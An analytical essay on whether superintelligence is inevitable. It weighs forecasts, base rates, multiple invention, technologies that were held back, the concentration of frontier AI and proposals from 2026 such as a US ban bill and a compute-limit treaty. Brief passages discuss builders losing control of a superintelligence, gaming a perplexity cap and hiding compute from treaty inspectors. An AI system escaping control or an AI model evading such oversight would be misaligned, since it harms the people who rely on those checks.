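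Experts and superforecasters still disagree about whether AI progress will soon speed up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which participants estimated the probability that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts on AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Such a speedup would triple the pace of progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was 1.9 times.

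Anyone who expected superintelligence to be a century away because AI would need decades to solve hard mathematical problems should change their mind a good deal, though, since that reason no longer holds. People who doubted AI's physical skill, or its judgement in work that nobody can assess quickly, have much less reason to change theirs. A better test of those doubts will come in 2030, when the tournament's organisers score a question on whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts 9%.

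### Which past cases to count

Another way to estimate the chance of superintelligence is to start from a base rate, the share of similar cases in which the predicted thing happened. This requires choosing a set of similar cases, called a reference class, and superintelligence belongs to many such classes.

| Reference class | Share that happened on time |
| --- | --- |
| Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations | under 50% |
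| Their innovations in computing and communications | about 80% |
| Forecasts of human-level AI whose deadline has passed | 0% |

Each row is accurate, and someone could choose any of them in good faith. The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks, because every technology has a record of 0% until it arrives, as powered flight did in 1902. Most entries in the middle row were products that engineers could already sketch, so that row probably overstates the chances of a technology that nobody knows how to build.

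The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of success after repeated failures. If we know only that n attempts have failed, the rule gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that at least one of the next m attempts will succeed. AI has been a research field since 1956. If each of the 70 years since then counts as one failed attempt at AGI, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%.

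But a year of AI research in 1960 involved a handful of people, and a year now involves many thousands with vastly more computing. If we count attempts by the amount of research done, and the next decade sees as much research as the previous seven combined, then m equals n and the chance is about 50%. The two calculations use the same facts and differ only in how they define an attempt.

Tom Davidson developed this approach in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, and estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He meant this as a starting point for someone who knew how long people had been trying to build AGI but had not looked at how close they were. The large amount of evidence now available on how close they are should count for more than which row of the table one chooses. The base rates are most useful as a check on confidence. Kahn and Wiener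 chose the hundred innovations they were most confident about, and even in the field where their forecasts were most accurate, about one in five did not arrive in time.

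## Independent invention, abandoned technologies and attempts to limit AI

The unconditional claim, that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone else chooses, depends on how well people can hold back a technology. Supporters of the claim often cite inventions that several people made independently, while critics cite valuable technologies that people held back.

### Inventions with several inventors

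On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and on the same day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical design. Ten years later Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. The world would have had telephones and cheap aluminium even without Bell and Hall.

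The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases of independent invention in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any one inventor. Some entries are generous. For example, they counted the flying machine as a multiple invention, with Samuel Langley as one of the claimants, although his piloted aircraft crashed on both of its launches.

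In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton called multiple discovery the normal pattern in science and said that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Many multiple discoveries go unnoticed because researchers drop a problem when they hear that somebody else has solved it. Merton also noticed that scholars had been independently rediscovering multiple discovery itself for well over a century.

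The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *What Technology Wants* that technologies converge on general forms, while their details depend on chance and personality. At least 23 people made incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, with different filaments, wires and bases, so Kelly considers the electric bulb inevitable but not Edison's version of it. His best example comes from the Second World War, when secrecy kept nuclear physicists apart. Six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each worked out the formula for the critical mass needed for a chain reaction.

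That example also shows that a discovery may not lead to a finished technology. Only two of the six teams used the formula in their experiments, and only one of those produced a bomb. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly accepts that convincing proof of inevitability would require running history again and getting the same result.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, apply this history to AI. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Each technology depends on earlier ones, they argue, so people can do little to change the order in which technologies appear, and invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. By their estimate, the computing needed to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but can't keep from reaching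 the valley floor. They predict the automation of all jobs rather than superintelligence, but their argument would apply to both.

### How replaceable inventors are

Lists of inventions made independently by more than one person can't show how common such inventions are, because they leave out those with only one inventor. Economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to count both kinds. In structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein structure they solve, two or more teams independently solved the same structure in 2.9% of cases. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar rate, about 2.5% per project. If the chance that somebody else publishes a given idea is 2–3% a year, an idea its discoverer abandons has a 54–67% chance of still being unpublished twenty years later.

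Important ideas attract more people, so somebody is more likely to publish them in any given year. If that yearly chance is 10%, the chance that nobody publishes within twenty years falls to 12%. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), the writer Brian Potter examined about 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970. Other people had described or attempted 105 of them (55%) in a way that could have worked, and for 72 (38%) somebody else had succeeded or nearly succeeded. These rates are far higher than those for ordinary papers, but they don't support the patent scholar Mark Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that separate teams invent almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time.

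Several companies are openly pursuing superintelligence with similar methods, so it is hardly an overlooked idea. If one of them closed, the others would carry on. Barnett and colleagues are right about that much.

Multiple invention is evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, but the claim that superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does is about whole societies, which might be able to stop every inventor. Suppose ten companies each have a 30% chance of building superintelligence, independently of one another. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%, and if one company gives up, it is still 96%. A law that every government enforced would act on all ten companies at once, and these figures don't show how well it would work.

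In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under "still poorly identified" conditions. Historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed. Merton warned that if funders supported only one or two groups on each problem to avoid duplication, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He meant this as advice for keeping science productive, but anyone who wanted to slow a field down could use it too.

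The evidence also leaves out inventions that nobody made. According to Kelly, the psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists into 1,546 cases and found that the numbers of inventions with two, three, four or more inventors follow a Poisson distribution, which describes rare, random events. Kelly infers from this that inventors are interchangeable. But if possible inventions have μ independent inventors on average, the same distribution implies that a share of e^(−μ) has none. With an average of one, 37% of possible inventions would have no inventor, 37% would have one and 26% would have more. The share with no inventor falls below 1% only if the average exceeds 4.6. About two-thirds of inventions would then have at least four inventors, whereas only 38% of Potter's had even a second success or near-success. Somebody may still make the missing inventions later, so the model suggests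 long delays rather than permanent gaps.

Societies that had no contact with each other come closest to Kelly's test of running history twice. Barnett and colleagues point out that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and the concept of zero. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never built carts, even though they moved heavy loads over long distances. Clancy gives a more recent example from Cold War mathematics. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, but Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems.

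These cases support convergence over thousands of years much better than over decades. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia around 3200 BC and in Mexico more than two thousand years later. If superintelligence were inevitable only on a scale of thousands of years, a society that decided against it could go without it for longer than most civilisations have lasted.

### Technologies that people held back

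In *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts, which also runs the large surveys of AI researchers, studied three technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue. They are geoengineering (here, releasing reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet), nuclear power, and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. The study's estimates are very rough.

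| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups who opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition, national bans, costly regulation |
| Vaccine challenge trials | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards |

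The project's own summary, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, gives somewhat different figures. It puts the cost of forgoing nuclear power at tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries, and is less definite about challenge trials, which it says might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month. American utilities cancelled many reactors because demand had slowed, so the nuclear estimate also includes some losses that restraint didn't cause.

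AI Impacts thinks the main reason for doubt is that the people who held back might not have received much of the value. For example, a drug company could not have charged for all the lives an earlier vaccine would have saved. This explanation is weaker for geoengineering, which AI Impacts expects to cost only $1–10 billion a year, while a country that received 1% of the benefit would gain $10–100 billion. Most of that benefit lies in the future, so it makes sense that no country has started, but it is surprising that opponents managed to block even small experiments. Scientists largely avoided the subject until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than 20-fold.

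Restraint can also reinforce itself. Nuclear reactors were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until opposition and regulation slowed construction around 1970. Engineers then had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and high costs became another reason not to build. Regulators have little reason to reverse this, because the public blames them for accidents but seldom for benefits that never arrived.

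The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives a much longer list of abandoned technologies in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. The Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. Governments have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them.

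Maas thinks lists of abandoned technologies underestimate restraint, because a weapon that nobody built leaves little historical record and people later assume it would never have worked. That is plausible, but it is just as easy to overestimate restraint. When an official cancels a bad project for ordinary reasons, the decision may look like restraint decades later. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for example, are also on the list, and governments gave them up partly because of cost. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to untangle, and attributes only a few cases to real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion.

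The nuclear weapons programmes show why a high rate of restraint may not be enough to keep a technology from being built. If 35 programmes each had an independent 90% chance of ending without a bomb, there would be only a 2.5% chance that all of them did. In practice the decisions weren't independent, and some countries, such as South Korea, could give up their programmes because an ally with nuclear weapons protected them. For most purposes it matters a great deal that Sweden and Switzerland have no bomb, but similar restraint by some countries wouldn't refute the unconditional claim about superintelligence, which requires only one builder.

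### When restraint fails

Barnett and colleagues accept that people can hold back some technologies. They say countries could do without nuclear power because coal, gas and hydroelectricity do nearly the same job for nearly the same price. Nobody has cloned a human being, but cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about a generation. They expect restraint to fail when a technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages that nothing else can provide. In the 1990s, for example, the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years as the software spread around the world.

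Drago objects that this theory is unfalsifiable, because anyone can say an abandoned technology's advantage can't have been decisive. The objection is fair if people judge the advantage only after they know the outcome, but they can test the theory by judging the advantage from what was known beforehand.

Nuclear power fits reasonably well. So do challenge trials, because ordinary trials were a slower substitute. Geoengineering fits less well, since it could cool the planet within months or years and no alternative works as fast. Barnett and colleagues could reply that geoengineering gives no country an edge over its rivals, because all countries would share the cooling. That is a good reply, but it makes competition the deciding factor rather than the size of the benefit.

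Military cases support that reading. Maas lists Japan's 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, though in practice this was closer to strict control. Guns gave a quick and overwhelming advantage, yet the policy lasted as long as Japan was at peace and had little contact with foreign powers. It became untenable after American warships arrived in 1853. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, when it already had nuclear weapons as a substitute. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

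The theory fits these cases fairly well, but its central prediction rests on very few of them. Nuclear weapons may be the only modern technology that was clearly quick, overwhelming and without a substitute, and nobody made a serious attempt to prevent the first one, which the United States built in secret during a war. An American plan for international control failed in 1946, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. This single failure, between two governments that deeply distrusted each other, is some evidence that restraint is difficult, but it can't establish that it always fails.

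It is also unclear whether superintelligence belongs in the same category. Weaker AI systems could partly substitute for it by supplying many of the same benefits, including most of the medical and commercial ones. And superintelligence would be an advantage as a weapon only to someone who could control it. Borretti argues in *On Inevitability* that the people who built a superintelligence would lose control of it, so the wealth it created would not go to them. If the leaders of the United States and China came to believe this, each would have a selfish reason to stop and to want the other to stop. If they expected to keep control, the comparison with nuclear weapons would be much closer. The determinist argument therefore depends on what governments believe about the danger, and evidence can change those beliefs.

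### How few can build frontier AI

Borretti counts only two companies at the frontier of AI, both in the same city, though Google is arguably a third. Borretti also observes that researchers keep moving between the leading companies and take their methods with them. Borretti contrasts this situation with nuclear weapons, which even poor, isolated North Korea managed to build. Only the United States and China are competing at the frontier of AI, and Europe has little presence there.

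The hardware is just as concentrated. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, and it relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to such work. Inspectors could far more easily watch a group of that size than everyone who can copy encryption software.

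Better methods will erode this advantage. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient every year, training that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years. If the trend continued long enough, ordinary computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. They also estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, somebody else would reach today's frontier in perhaps a couple of years.

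AI also lacks some features that made restraint easier in the past. Maas found that governments more readily gave up projects with a long and uncertain path to completion and nothing useful to sell along the way. Unlike a half-finished bomb, each generation of AI models earns money that helps pay for the next. Many of the abandoned projects were each controlled by a single institution, which could end them with one decision. AI Impacts adds that inspectors can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre that is training a new model from one that is updating a search engine.

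Limits on AI may also need to be more complete than limits on nuclear power. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so preventing half of them removes about half of the risk. But if one superintelligence could endanger everybody, as AI Impacts thinks possible, a policy that stopped nine projects out of ten would still have failed.

On balance, concentration makes a halt practical for now if the United States and China both want one. It doesn't make them want one, and it will probably matter less each year.

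### Proposals in late 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in the United States. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it US policy to seek similar bans worldwide. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

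The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part is closer to a definition of AGI, and arguably includes systems that millions of people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) makes this objection. The problem is real, but better drafting could fix it, and it has no bearing on whether a ban would work.

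If the bill fails, we will learn very little. Suppose it has a 99% chance of failing if nobody can stop superintelligence, and a 95% chance if a determined effort could. Failure would then favour the view that nobody can stop it by a likelihood ratio of only 1.04. Passage would favour the opposite view by a ratio of 5, because the bill would have a 5% chance of passing if people can stop superintelligence and a 1% chance if they can't. Even if it passed, the more important evidence would come later, when an American company could make a fortune by breaking the law or a Chinese company moved ahead.

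On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a weaker form of restraint, in which AI companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

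Their suggested measure is perplexity, e raised to the power of the pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures and offering to collaborate, but warned that the measure is easy to game. A company could stay within the limit and improve its models by reinforcement learning instead, as OpenAI did between GPT-4o and o3.

Such an agreement would be good evidence of restraint only if it stopped a company from training or releasing a model that it could build and expected to profit from. Companies can easily accept a limit they don't expect to reach soon. Barnett and colleagues would be supported if the companies raised the limit whenever one of them approached it, or if the agreement collapsed after a company outside it took the lead.

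Governments have agreed on even less. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control. The US Treasury Secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentioned this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

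Such talks are little evidence of whether the two countries will ever limit AI, since rivals often discuss weapons that they go on building. A cap on training that each could verify, and that both kept even when one was ahead, would be much stronger evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. If both leaders sincerely wanted a cap and still couldn't agree on how to check it, that would support the view.

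The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to solve that problem. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The largest known run, for Grok 4, was about 500 times the upper limit, so developers couldn't train new models at anything like the current scale, though they could keep using existing ones. The United States and China would lead enforcement. Inspectors would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and check how their owners use them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a monitored site.

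An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use half of that in practice. Sixteen H100s would then need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and four years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not get far. Better algorithms would let it get further each year, which is why the treaty would also prohibit some AI research. Governments would enforce this ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This ban is probably the weakest part of the plan, because researchers can develop ideas without equipment that inspectors could count.

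Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would have worked if governments had adopted it in 2025, but concede that governments lacked the political will. They expect a halt to last for decades if necessary. If it held for thirty years while the knowledge and factories needed for superintelligence existed, that would be strong evidence against the claim that superintelligence is unconditionally inevitable.

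If somebody builds superintelligence and no government has ever signed such a treaty, the unconditional claim will remain untested. Its supporters would have a better case if the United States and China signed the treaty, inspected each other's data centres and punished violations, and a hidden project still succeeded.
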